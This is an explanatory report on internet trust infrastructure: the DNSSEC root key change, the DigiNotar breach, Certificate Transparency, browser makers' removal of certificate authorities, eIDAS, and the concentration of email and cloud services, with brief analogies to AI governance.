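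The delay was reasonable even though the key change went smoothly. It gave ICANN a year to find out what the reports meant, and it carried little risk because nobody had broken the old key.

### The change of October 2026

ICANN had planned to change the key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted that schedule. ICANN generated a replacement in April 2023 but abandoned it because the modules were reaching the end of their supported life. It generated another in Virginia in April 2024, installed a copy in California that July, and published the key in the root zone on 11 January 2025.

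ICANN announced in July 2026 that more than 95% of reporting resolvers had adopted the new key, close to the pattern before the 2018 change. But that figure doesn't show what share of users were ready for the new key, because many resolvers send no reports, and one that does may serve a single laptop or millions of people.

Huston tried to count users instead. His team at APNIC places online advertisements that make people's browsers look up special test names. If a resolver supports the test and trusts a particular key, it answers normally for one name and returns an error for another. In April 2026 the results suggested that fewer than 20% of users whose resolvers check signatures were ready for the new key. After Huston added another test to make the signal clearer, the share fell to 12%, and another 7% clearly lacked the new key.

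Huston didn't believe that readiness was so low. A device that gets an error from one resolver normally tries another, so a single resolver that doesn't support the test can spoil the result. He concluded, "We just don't know", and expected no better data before October. The outcome supports his doubts, because if four fifths of the users behind checking resolvers had been unprepared, more than a quarter of everyone online would have been at risk of losing access to most names.

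Nothing like that happened on 11 October. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German report from the following days, found no large outages, but it did find an administrator whose mail had stopped moving on servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system. On 15 October ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was evaluating reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, which runs Japan's top-level domain.

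*ASUS missed the key* (Niiranen, 2026) documents one of the failures in detail. Niiranen tested a year-old ASUS router the day after the change. Its latest official software, from 31 August, contained only the old key. Reddit's main page loaded, but the router rejected the servers that hold the site's images, along with two unrelated websites. Google's and Cloudflare's resolvers found all of them. Because some names still worked, the problem looked like a fault in individual websites. ICANN had warned that unprepared networks would suffer "total DNS resolution failures", but this router's failure was only partial a day after the change.

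ASUS had 21 months' notice after the new key appeared in the root zone, and volunteers who make alternative software for its routers had added the key in February. The company's failure indicates how hard an emergency replacement would be. If someone stole the key signing key, ICANN couldn't rely on it to vouch for a new key, since the thief could use it to vouch for a false one. Manufacturers and network operators would have to install the replacement by other means within days, on equipment that some of them fail to update in almost two years. The elaborate effort to prevent a theft therefore makes sense, even though a thief would also need a way to send resolvers forged data, such as control of a network they use.

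ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and generate another key in April. According to Domain Brief, that key will use a different signature method, and the present method is due to be retired in 2029.

### What the quorum doesn't control

The officers approve Verisign's working keys without seeing the root zone that Verisign will sign with them. They have no say in whether .ru stays in the zone, which is decided through the ICANN process that replaced Commerce Department approval. If Verisign signed a root zone that left out a country's domain, resolvers would accept the signature as valid. The deletion would be public, but no officer would have had a chance to stop it.

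The officers could refuse to attend the next ceremony. If five of the seven at one site refused, the three needed for a ceremony couldn't assemble there, but ICANN could move it to the other site unless five refused there too. Even ten officers acting together couldn't block a particular change to the zone. They could only let the approval of all the working keys expire, in some cases months later, and resolvers that check signatures would then reject every name. That makes the threat hardly credible in a dispute about one domain.

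The officers live in many countries, which gives some protection against pressure from any one government, but both sites are in the United States. A US court could order ICANN to keep the officers out of both buildings or to drill open their boxes, and an officer in another country could do little except object in public. Moving one site abroad would make it harder for one government to seize or disable every copy of the key. But it wouldn't stop a US court from ordering ICANN and Verisign to change the zone, because Verisign could sign the new version in the United States with a working key that the officers had already approved.

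## Why did one compromised certificate authority endanger every website?

A thief would have to get past ICANN's staff and three crypto officers to misuse the root's signing key. Impersonating Google in 2011 was easier, because browsers accepted a certificate for any website from any certificate authority on their list. An attacker could pick the authority with the worst security, regardless of which one Google used.

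The arrangement spread power, since no single company controlled who got a certificate. But a website owner who chose a careful authority was still exposed to the careless ones.

Several people have to act together to use the root's signing key, so it is under joint control. Requiring more people makes misuse harder but also slows legitimate use. Certificate authorities had separate control, because each could issue a certificate for any website on its own. Adding authorities made it harder to deny anyone a certificate but easier to forge one. Full copies of a model's weights carry a similar risk, because if ten companies each have a copy, a thief needs to steal from only one of them.

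Suppose there are 100 authorities, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance that at least one is compromised that year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. With ten authorities, it would be about 5%. If browsers instead required certificates from two particular authorities that the website had named, an attacker would have to compromise both, and the chance of both being compromised in the same year would be one in 40,000.

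These figures are invented, and authorities aren't equally secure. If one of the hundred is badly run and has a 20% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 51%. Making the other 99 perfectly secure would only lower it to 20%.

### Comodo and DigiNotar

In March 2011, an attacker using an Iranian internet address obtained nine forged certificates from the certificate authority Comodo through an Italian reseller. Bassill's *DigiNotar* points out that the trust model had a structural problem regardless of who was responsible. The reseller made this problem slightly worse, because an authority that uses resellers depends on their security as well as its own.

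DigiNotar, a Dutch company that began in 1998 as a venture among notaries, issued certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures, and Dutch government services such as vehicle and property registration. The security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in at DigiNotar, first for the company and then for the Dutch interior ministry. Its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), reconstructs what happened.

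The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, then reached the office network, apparently with a database password stored in a file on one of the web servers. By 1 July the intruder was in the network that held the eight servers for issuing certificates.

That network was supposed to be the safest part of the company. The servers were in a room behind a hand scanner, a PIN and a double set of doors, but the intruder controlled them through remote desktop. A firewall separated the network from the company's others, but its rules had many exceptions. Prins (2011) adds in the interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*, that the public web servers ran outdated software and that the servers his team examined had no antivirus protection. All the certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, so one user name and password gave access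 to all of them, and the password was easy to crack.

After eight days of trying, the intruder issued his first forged certificate, for Google, on 10 July. Fox-IT counted 531 forgeries issued by 20 July, including some in the names of Skype, Facebook, Twitter, the CIA and Mossad. The real number may be higher, because the servers kept their logs on their own disks and the intruder had deleted some of them.

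### How the intruder got around the two-person rule

On paper, DigiNotar also had joint control, because two employees had to approve each ordinary certificate request. The company kept its signing keys in hardware security modules, as ICANN does, and an employee had to insert a smartcard and enter a PIN to activate a key.

But many of the keys were active all the time, because the servers used them to sign routine lists of revoked certificates. While a key was active, the module signed what the server's software sent it. The two employees' approval was only an entry in a different program's database. The intruder needed control of only the certificate server, and bypassed the approval by giving that server instructions directly.

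One of DigiNotar's keys seems to have escaped misuse. The company told the investigators that the smartcard for its retail payments authority had stayed in a vault throughout. The intruder got into that authority's server and installed password-cracking tools on it, but he couldn't have signed anything while the key was inactive. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that he could have misused any of the company's other keys. DigiNotar had no records of when it had activated them.

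Keeping every smartcard in a vault would have been safer, but a company that issues certificates every day can't easily hold an ICANN-style ceremony for each one.

### A month of interception

A forged certificate is useful only if the attacker can also direct people to a fake site. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the DigiNotar attacker most likely did this by feeding false addresses to resolvers, the kind of forgery DNSSEC is meant to prevent. A browser that reached the fake Google site would find a valid DigiNotar signature and treat the connection as secure. The attacker could then read the user's email and use it to reset passwords for other services.

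As a further safeguard, browsers could ask the issuing authority whether it had revoked the certificate. As was standard at the time, DigiNotar's system returned "good" for any serial number it hadn't revoked, including numbers it had no record of issuing. Between 30 July and 29 August, it returned "good" 654,313 times for the forged Google certificate, to 298,140 internet addresses.

About 95% of the requests came from Iran. Most of the other addresses the investigators sampled belonged to proxies and similar services, which people in Iran may well have been using. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address and one person can use several. Some older browsers, such as Internet Explorer 6, didn't send these requests.

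Someone calling himself ComodoHacker claimed responsibility for both break-ins, and Fox-IT found a script at DigiNotar containing a phrase that also appeared in the Comodo attack. In a message that SecurityWeek quotes, he presented the DigiNotar attack as revenge for the conduct of Dutch troops during the 1995 Srebrenica massacre. Revenge may explain why he chose a Dutch company, but it doesn't explain the interception. Prins inferred from the list of forged names and the location of the victims that the aim was to spy on private communications in Iran.

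The attack came to light because Google had built Chrome to apply stricter rules to certificates for Google's own sites. On 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum. A browser that made only the standard checks would have shown no warning. Hoogstraaten and colleagues also found a few hundred requests about other certificates that DigiNotar couldn't identify. These might have been tests or smaller attacks, and nobody raised the alarm about them.

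### Forty-one days of silence

DigiNotar had known about the break-in since 19 July. Staff had repaired an automatic test that compared issued certificates with the company's office records, and it showed certificates that nobody had requested. The company revoked 332 forgeries by 27 July and hired outside experts. But it couldn't revoke a certificate without its serial number, and the records it searched didn't include the remaining forgeries, one of which the attacker used against Google's users.

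DigiNotar believed it had contained the problem and kept quiet. On 28 July it found that someone in Iran had been checking the validity of one of the forged certificates, which should have shaken that belief. The company's contract obliged it to report serious incidents to the agency in charge of government certificates, according to *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a review by the Dutch government's internal audit service (Dirkx, 2012). The large-scale interception began on 4 August, 16 days after the first discovery. If DigiNotar had warned browser makers straight away, they could have stopped trusting it before most of the victims were affected. But its business depended entirely on being trusted, so it had a strong reason to hope the problem would go away.

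### Removing DigiNotar

Browser makers could block the forged Google certificate once it was public, but not forgeries that nobody had found. The intruder might also have made certificates that matched genuine ones in everything except the key. Browser makers therefore had to reject every certificate from DigiNotar, including the genuine ones. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla moved to do so after news spread of more than 500 forgeries, some in the names of intelligence agencies.

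This was a serious problem for the Dutch government, which didn't know how many DigiNotar certificates its agencies had or what they used them for. On 3 September it publicly withdrew its trust in the company and, with the agreement of DigiNotar's owner, took over running its certificate business. Dirkx calls the takeover a leap in the dark because its legal basis wasn't fully worked out. The government also persuaded Microsoft to delay its update in the Netherlands by a week. The delay kept public services working but left Dutch users of Microsoft's software trusting a compromised authority for longer.

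The telecoms regulator, OPTA, struck DigiNotar off its register on 14 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, about three weeks after the news broke. Associations of notaries and bailiffs sued to keep their members' certificates valid until they had replacements, and lost. The authorities were still leaving the tax administration's certificates in place in November, accepting a risk they considered minimal.

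Once the browser makers removed DigiNotar, it could do no more harm. But they had no milder penalty that would have kept users safe, and much of the burden fell on customers who had done nothing wrong. An authority with many more customers would have been much harder to remove.

### What the auditors had checked

DigiNotar had passed its audits. In its *Independent Auditors' Report* (2008), PricewaterhouseCoopers accepted management's statement that DigiNotar's controls gave "reasonable assurance" that it protected its keys and certificates. The auditors had tested a selection of transactions and assessed how well the controls worked. They noted one exception, that the certificates lacked a field for the customer's business category. They also warned that fraud might go undetected and that their conclusions might not hold in future. PricewaterhouseCoopers issued its last audit report on DigiNotar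 in March 2011, three months before the break-in.

Such audits mostly examined procedures. *Evaluatie PKI* (2012), a review by the consultants IJzinga and Vlug of the two Dutch government-supervised schemes that DigiNotar belonged to, found that the auditors were accredited to audit management systems, not IT. The auditors did look at samples of the technology, but nothing clearly required them to do so systematically. The forged website certificates fell outside both schemes, under the browser makers' rules. However, DigiNotar relied on a single statement of compliance for both its website certificates and its work under the schemes, so the same weakness probably affected both.

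The audits were also predictable. Dirkx reports that auditors examined the whole system every three years and parts of it in the years between, and never came unannounced.

Certificate authorities hired their own auditors, under contracts that kept the findings confidential. According to IJzinga and Vlug, auditors recorded departures from the rules but in practice didn't withdraw their approval over them. Getting an important component configured properly sometimes took several years. An auditor who withdrew approval might have put a paying client out of business.

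The government's supervisors did little checking of their own. OPTA asked for the audit reports once a year, usually around August, and hadn't yet asked for the one from March. Officials at the interior ministry assumed that DigiNotar kept its government systems separate from the rest, and trusted the auditor to have checked this. The apparent layers of supervision therefore all depended on one audit, which DigiNotar had paid for.

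DigiNotar's bankruptcy trustee later cited the audits in the company's defense, arguing that the auditor had never objected to the single Windows domain or the lack of central logging. OPTA's *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012), the regulator's ruling on the trustee's appeal, rejects this argument because an auditor's silence about a security measure doesn't show that the measure is adequate. That is surely right, but awkward for OPTA, which had itself relied on the auditor's approval until the break-in.

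Technical testing didn't fully solve the problem either. DigiNotar paid a security firm for regular penetration tests, in which experts try to break in, but in the summer of 2011 it still had a weak password and unpatched web servers. Hoogstraaten and colleagues advise authorities not to use the same testers every time.

In *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, a thread he started on Mozilla's security mailing list, Schultze (2011) asked whether Mozilla would keep accepting audits from PricewaterhouseCoopers. A Mozilla representative replied that Mozilla hadn't decided yet. Jean-Marc Desperrier saw three possible explanations for the failure: the audit standard was too weak, DigiNotar had misled its auditors, or the auditors had done a bad job. The Dutch evidence points mainly to a weak standard, but outsiders couldn't rule out the other two explanations while the full reports stayed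 confidential.

Lucas Adamski suggested suspending any auditor whose approved client was later compromised, for six months the first time and for life the third time. This would give auditors a reason to look harder, but it would also punish some for attacks that no reasonable audit could have prevented. Florian Weimer wanted authorities to publish every certificate they issued, so that website owners could look for forgeries themselves. Eddy Nigg, who worked for a certificate authority, doubted that his competitors would agree to reveal their customer lists. An intruder could also leave his forgeries off the public list. Browser makers later dealt with this by refusing certificates that weren't on it.

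## How were certificate authorities brought under control?

After DigiNotar, browser makers still couldn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but they could make one much harder to hide. *Certificate Transparency*, by three Google engineers (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), described public logs of certificates that anyone can read and that nobody, including the log's operator, can secretly rewrite.

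### How a certificate log works

Before a certificate authority issues a certificate for a bakery's website, it sends the log a draft containing a marker that makes browsers reject it. The log checks that the draft comes from a known authority, which keeps out spam, and immediately returns a signed timestamp. By issuing this timestamp, the log's operator promises to add the certificate within a fixed period, usually 24 hours.

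The authority puts the timestamp in the finished certificate. When someone visits the bakery's site, the browser checks the log's signature and rejects a certificate that has no valid timestamp. The browser does this without contacting the log, so the visitor doesn't have to wait.

People also need a way to catch an operator that breaks its promise. The log therefore runs each certificate through a hash function, which turns any data into a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows how to make two different certificates with the same fingerprint.

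With eight certificates, the log starts with eight hashes. It combines them in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It does this again to get two, and once more to get a single top hash, which the operator signs. Changing any of the eight certificates would change the top hash.

The operator proves that certificate 3 is in the log by supplying three hashes: the hash of certificate 4, the joint hash of certificates 1 and 2, and the joint hash of certificates 5 to 8. Anyone can hash certificate 3, combine the result with these three in turn, and check whether the final hash matches the signed top hash.

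Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof that a certificate is in it. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, the proof for a log of a billion certificates takes about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, 30 hashes come to 960 bytes.

A second kind of proof shows that the operator has only added entries. If the log had four certificates yesterday and has eight today, yesterday's top hash is the joint hash of certificates 1 to 4. The operator supplies the joint hash of certificates 5 to 8. If the two combine to give today's top hash, nobody has altered or removed the first four. For a log of a billion entries, this proof needs at most 31 hashes.

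A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to the bakery and the other to a victim. People can catch this by comparing the signed top hashes they have received, because two conflicting hashes prove the operator cheated. Laurie and colleagues left how to compare the hashes to a later document. Chrome reduces the risk by requiring timestamps from at least two logs.

Programs called monitors download every new entry and look for certificates that a website's owner didn't request. The bakery can sign up to get an email whenever a certificate for its name appears.

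Logs expose false certificates but don't prevent them. A browser will accept a forgery that has valid timestamps, and the attacker can use it until someone notices and gets it blocked. If the website's owner never checks the logs, they may never find out. A public log of AI safety tests would have the same limitation. But an attacker now has to log a forged certificate publicly before browsers will accept it, so Google could find a forgery like DigiNotar's within about a day.

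In April 2018, Chrome began to require logging for all new certificates. Apple followed later that year, and Firefox in 2025. The IETF published a revised design, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), but browsers still use the original timestamps. Since June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has also required authorities to log the draft before issuing the certificate.

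### Removing an authority that millions of people use

Symantec was a much harder case than DigiNotar, because in 2015 it had issued about 30% of the valid certificates on the web. That September, Google found certificates for its own domain in the logs. Symantec's staff had made them as a test, without Google's permission.

In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found more improper Symantec certificates in the logs. Google investigated and concluded that Symantec had let outside companies issue certificates in its name without supervising them properly. Google said at least 30,000 certificates were affected, while Symantec said only 127 were wrong. Google's figure included certificates that nobody had shown to be false, because they came from companies whose checks Google no longer trusted.

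Removing Symantec overnight would have broken a large part of the web, so Google spread the removal over 2018. Chrome rejected Symantec's older certificates from April and the rest from October. Symantec sold its certificate business to its competitor DigiCert, which issued replacements from its own systems. Even with a year's notice, more than 1% of the million most popular websites hadn't switched by October, and Mozilla postponed the final step of its own removal.

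Logs have since made gradual removal easier. A browser maker that wants to reject only an authority's new certificates has to know when the authority issued each one. The authority writes the date in the certificate and can lie about it, as the Chinese authority WoSign did to get around a ban on an outdated signature method. A timestamp from an independent log is much harder to fake. Chrome can therefore keep accepting certificates that the authority logged before a cutoff date and reject later ones. An affected website continues to work until its certificate expires, and its owner gets the next one from another authority.

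Google used this method in 2024 against Entrust, a large North American authority. Google objected to six years of rule violations and broken promises to improve, though nobody had stolen Entrust's keys. It stopped trusting certificates that Entrust issued after a cutoff in November. A few months later, Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

In 2025 Google did the same to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* explains that an authority must bring Chrome's users more value than risk. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, a blog post about the decision, describes it as another case of authorities failing to learn this. Google stopped trusting these authorities because it no longer believed they would prevent a disaster like the one that made browsers stop trusting DigiNotar.

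In October 2026, a researcher known as Wayne reported that he had the private keys for eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. An intermediate certificate lets an authority sign with a second key so that its main key can stay offline. eMudhra had generated these keys with so little randomness that anyone could calculate them from the public certificates and then sign certificates as eMudhra.

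The keys dated from April 2025, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a site that documents the incident, so for 18 months anyone who spotted the flaw could have forged a certificate for any website. Google's rules require a full audit every year, so at least one should have taken place in that time, but an outsider raised the alarm.

Browser makers responded quickly. Jackson reports in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla received the warning at 20:06 UTC on 17 October and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes how Google blocked them in Chrome without requiring users to update or restart. Apple blocked them on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October.

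The logs contained no certificates signed with the eight keys during the exposed period, so attackers could not have used the keys to fool a browser that requires logging. But a lot of other software accepts certificates without a timestamp, and nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against it. Linux distributions and programming languages such as Go and Python needed their own fixes, some of which took days.

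Google removed the eMudhra root certificate it associated with the weak keys. EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026) reports the company's first estimate that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates. Google was more lenient with eMudhra's other root, continuing to accept certificates logged before 16 November 2026, according to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*. Google said it set this cutoff because eMudhra hadn't convincingly shown that its other keys were safe. eMudhra is leaving the business.

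### Who decides how long a certificate lasts?

Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws*, a proposal to change the common rules for certificates needs two thirds of the votes cast by authorities, and half plus one of those cast by browser makers and other companies whose software uses certificates. On paper, each side can block the other. But the bylaws also state that the Forum has no regulatory power over anyone, and a long dispute over certificate lifetimes showed what that means in practice.

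A certificate records who controlled a website's name on the day the authority checked. If the owner sells the name a month later, she may still have a working certificate for it. A thief who copies the website's private key can also use it until the certificate expires. Authorities can revoke a certificate early, but browsers don't always detect this. Expiry is more reliable because every browser can read the expiry date. A key stolen at a random point in a certificate's life remains useful for an average of 199 days if the certificate lasts 398 days, but less than 24 days if it lasts 47.

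When certificates have shorter lifetimes, the authorities' customers have to replace them more often. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017), the authorities rejected a 398-day limit by 24 votes to 1, and the browser makers split evenly. The Forum settled on 825 days. Google proposed 398 days again in the Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), and the authorities voted it down by 20 to 11.

In *Ballot SC22*, Entrust's representative, Bailey (2019), complained that the proposal dealt with hypothetical problems and lacked a proper security analysis. He cited a survey in which 81% of the DigiCert customers who responded opposed it. About 70% had no automatic way to replace certificates, so they would have had to do the extra work by hand.

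Apple imposed the limit anyway, announcing in March 2020 that its devices would reject certificates issued from 1 September if they were valid for more than 398 days (*About upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (2020)). Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla replied that she would have preferred a decision by the Forum, but "the ball is already rolling". Mozilla and Google announced the same limit that July, according to iTnews' *September ushers in halved TLS cert lifespans*. The Forum adopted it on 16 July (Goodwin, *Certificate Lifetimes Reduced to One Year* (2020)).

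Authorities could ignore Apple, but their customers' websites would then have stopped working on iPhones. The authorities' veto therefore mattered only as long as the browser makers chose to respect it. The browser makers' veto is much stronger, because no authority can make a browser accept a certificate.

By 2025 open opposition had disappeared. Apple proposed a maximum of 47 days, and in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 authorities voted for it, five abstained and none voted against. All four browser makers that voted were in favor. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) sets out the schedule:

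- 200 days from 15 March 2026
- 100 days from 15 March 2027
- 47 days from 15 March 2029

Authorities will also have to check more often that a customer still controls the domain name. They could previously reuse a check for 398 days, so by the time a certificate expired, the check behind it could be 796 days old. From 2029, that check will be at most 57 days old.

The vote doesn't show that every authority was persuaded. Automatic renewal had become more common, which weakened the main objection, but the authorities also knew how Apple had responded to their last refusal. TWCA of Taiwan, which abstained, warned that websites that can't automate renewal might give up encryption altogether. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes TWCA's statement and points out that browsers show a fairly subtle warning for an unencrypted site but a much more alarming one for an expired certificate.

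Short certificate lifetimes also leave less time to deal with an outage. If websites renew when a third of a certificate's life remains, a 398-day certificate gives them about 133 days to find another authority, while a 47-day one gives them about 16. Short lifetimes also don't stop an attacker who holds an intermediate key like eMudhra's, because the attacker can make a new forgery whenever the last one expires. But all of an authority's genuine certificates will expire within seven weeks of a cutoff, so browser makers can remove even a very large authority quickly.

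The Forum has also made the check harder to cheat. An authority often asks an applicant to place a random code on the website, then looks for it. An attacker who diverts internet traffic near the authority can send the authority's request to a fake site with the right code. In 2018, Princeton researchers used domains they owned to show that this attack worked against several authorities.

Authorities now have to repeat the check from distant parts of the internet. By late 2026 the Forum's rules required at least four locations, rising to five on 15 December, and no more than one may disagree. This quorum of machines works well because diverting traffic near one location often leaves the others unaffected. It doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the website or its domain name, because every location would then get the same false answer.

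### How encryption became normal

HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, dates from the mid-1990s, but in late 2015 only about 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded used it. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish practical obstacles to adding security to an existing system, such as the computing it requires, from economic ones, such as costs that bring little benefit to the person paying. HTTPS faced both, because a certificate was awkward to install and cost money, and most visitors didn't notice whether a site had one.

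Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates to the public in December 2015. Software on the web server requests a certificate, proves that it controls the site and installs the certificate. Let's Encrypt made its certificates last only 90 days, partly to push people to automate renewal.

Governments and browser makers also pressed websites to adopt HTTPS. In June 2015 the White House ordered federal agencies to use it on all their public websites by the end of 2016. In January 2017 Chrome began labeling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. By early 2020, 81% of the pages loaded in Firefox used HTTPS.

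These changes came so close together that it's hard to separate their effects. Free certificates probably mattered most to small websites that wouldn't have paid. Large companies could already afford certificates, so the warnings probably influenced them more. The federal order covered few sites, but it created demand early and set an example.

A certificate proves only that the visitor has reached the site named in the address bar. A fraudster who registers a name similar to a bank's can get a free certificate for it as easily as an honest business can, so wider encryption didn't make websites trustworthy.

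The spread of HTTPS also made browser makers more powerful. When few sites used HTTPS, a website could manage without a certificate from an authority that browsers trusted, but now almost every site needs one.

### The power of the browser makers

Four companies (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) effectively regulate certificate authorities. They decide which authorities to trust, which certificate logs to accept and what conduct deserves removal. Google also runs a certificate authority, so it judges its competitors.

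Browser makers' rules do more than punish misconduct. DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026) told customers that Chrome would remove three of its root certificates on 1 July 2026, because Google wants roots that serve only websites. From September 2027 Google will normally allow each authority only two roots, and DigiCert is moving its customers to newer ones to comply. Google is also phasing out keys more than 15 years old. These precautions are sensible, but the certificate authorities have no vote on them.

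The CA/Browser Forum can make decisions without Google, whose Chrome browser is the most popular. Apple and Mozilla were the only browser makers to vote on the Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026) in July. Chunghwa Telecom also voted, a year after Chrome stopped trusting its new certificates. An authority can therefore remain a Forum member after losing Chrome's trust, but it can't stay in business on membership alone.

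Browser makers have used this power mostly to protect their users, and competition for those users gives them a reason to be careful. Google's policy requires authorities to report incidents publicly, so outsiders can judge much of the evidence. But an authority that thinks Google has treated it unfairly has no independent body to appeal to except a court.

In 2021, the European Commission challenged this arrangement by proposing changes to eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identity and trust services. Article 45 would require browsers to recognize "qualified" website certificates, which name the person or company behind a site and come from authorities that European governments supervise.

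The EU argued that people should be able to see who they are dealing with online, and that a few mostly American companies shouldn't decide alone which European certificate authorities to trust. Public supervisors answer to the law and, unlike Google, have to give reasons for their decisions.

In November 2023 more than 500 security researchers signed an open letter against the draft. They feared it would stop browser makers from imposing stricter security rules than the EU's, possibly including the requirement to log certificates. A government could then get an authority it controlled to issue false certificates and use them to read people's traffic, and browser makers might be unable to remove the authority without official permission. DigiNotar had already shown that weak supervision in one country could endanger people in others.

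The Commission denied that it wanted to weaken encryption or enable surveillance. The draft didn't order anyone to intercept traffic, but the researchers worried about how browser makers could respond if someone did. There was also reason to doubt the benefit. Chrome and Firefox had stopped displaying company names prominently in the address bar in 2019, after research found that most people didn't notice them.

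The final regulation came into force in May 2024. It still requires browser makers to recognize qualified certificates and display the owner's identity. Its preamble says they remain free to secure web traffic with the technology they think best, but a preamble can't override the articles. A new Article 45a lets a browser maker take precautions if it has "substantiated concerns" about a security breach or the integrity of particular certificates. It must then inform the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

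ETSI, a European standards body, has specified a way to avoid most of the conflict. A website can encrypt traffic with an ordinary certificate, which browser makers judge by their own rules, and use a separate qualified certificate only to name its owner. A false qualified certificate could then mislead visitors about who owns a site, but it wouldn't let anyone read their traffic.

The specification also allows a single qualified certificate to do both jobs, and then the limits on removal still matter. A browser maker could respond to another case like eMudhra's as quickly as before, because Article 45a lets it act first and explain afterwards. But the browser maker would have a weaker case for removing an authority like Entrust, which had a long record of broken promises but no known theft of its keys.

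## Why did open protocols end up dominated by a few companies?

Anyone can write a web browser because the protocols are public. Yet most people use Chrome, and four browser makers decide which certificate authorities can stay in business. This return of control to a few firms, despite protocols that let anyone take part, is called recentralization, and it has also happened in email, web hosting and online conversation.

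Mark Nottingham, who has worked on the web's protocols since the late 1990s, calls a function centralized when one organization or a small group has the exclusive power to "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" it. This definition comes from his 2023 essay *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, which appeared as RFC 9518 in the same series as the internet's standards but gives his own views, not the IETF's.

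A service that depends on a single machine or cable has a different problem. Engineers usually solve it by adding spares, but these don't change who controls the service. A company can run it on a million machines in fifty countries and still decide alone who may use it. Nottingham also sets aside political centralization, where one country can control a service worldwide, as American courts might be able to do with the root zone.

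Some centralization is useful or unavoidable. Domain names need one root zone, and two people who want to chat usually need a third party to help their devices find each other. Nottingham adds that card payments benefit from specialist firms, and that central moderation can enforce values a community shares. He worries most when few people think the centralization is necessary, nobody can hold the operator to account, and users can't replace it.

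### Network effects, spam, scale and defaults

A social network is worth joining if the people a user wants to reach are already on it. Ten people can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so a network with ten times the members has about a hundred times as many possible conversations. Most of those pairs will never want to talk, but newcomers still have good reason to pick the biggest network, and joining makes it bigger.

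The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that in summer 2026 Meta's Threads had 147 million daily users and X had 123.7 million, while Bluesky had about 3 million, according to The Desk. Such estimates are rough. Similarweb shows Threads growing by 21% in a year, but Platformer's *Are the Twitter clones in trouble?* cites figures from its competitor Apptopia that show Threads' daily use falling 61% from a peak in October 2024. Still, the errors would have to be enormous to close a gap of forty to one.

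Email mostly avoids this problem because a customer of the smallest provider can write to a customer of the largest. Chat could have worked the same way using XMPP, a protocol for chat between different providers' customers that the IETF published in 2004. Google's chat service began exchanging messages with other providers in 2006. But nobody has to follow a standard, and in 2013 Google started moving its users to a new service that didn't connect to outside servers. Nottingham notes that many of the largest XMPP services don't let their users exchange messages with people on other services.

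Email instead became concentrated because spam has made running a mail server hard work, although anyone can still do it. The owner has to list which machines may send mail for the domain, sign outgoing messages, and keep the server off other providers' blocklists. If Gmail's filters reject the server's mail, the owner loses contact with a large share of correspondents and has little chance of a successful appeal, while Google loses almost nothing. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began enforcing stricter rules for bulk senders, much as browser makers set rules for certificate authorities. Many owners give up and pay Google or Microsoft to handle their mail.

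A 2021 study by Liu and colleagues found that Google handled mail for more than a quarter of the domains studied among the million most popular websites, and Microsoft for about a tenth. Are We Decentralized Yet, a site that tracks concentration, still relies on these figures. The study counts domains, not users, so a bakery's domain counts as much as gmail.com.

Large cloud providers have lower costs per customer than small ones. Suppose a hundred companies each need ten servers on average, with a standard deviation of five. To cover nearly all its busy periods, each company needs twenty servers, two standard deviations above the average, so together they need 2,000. If their busy periods are independent, their combined demand averages 1,000 servers with a standard deviation of only 5 × √100, or 50, so a shared provider can serve them all with 1,100. The real saving is smaller, because many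 companies are busy at the same time, such as before Christmas. But a large provider also spreads the cost of engineers and security staff over more customers.

The market-research firm Synergy estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon took 29% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. These three firms contribute 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410, and the smaller ones add little. *Are We Decentralized Yet* treats anything below 1,500 as unconcentrated. So a cloud customer who wants a different supplier can find one, although moving may be slow and expensive.

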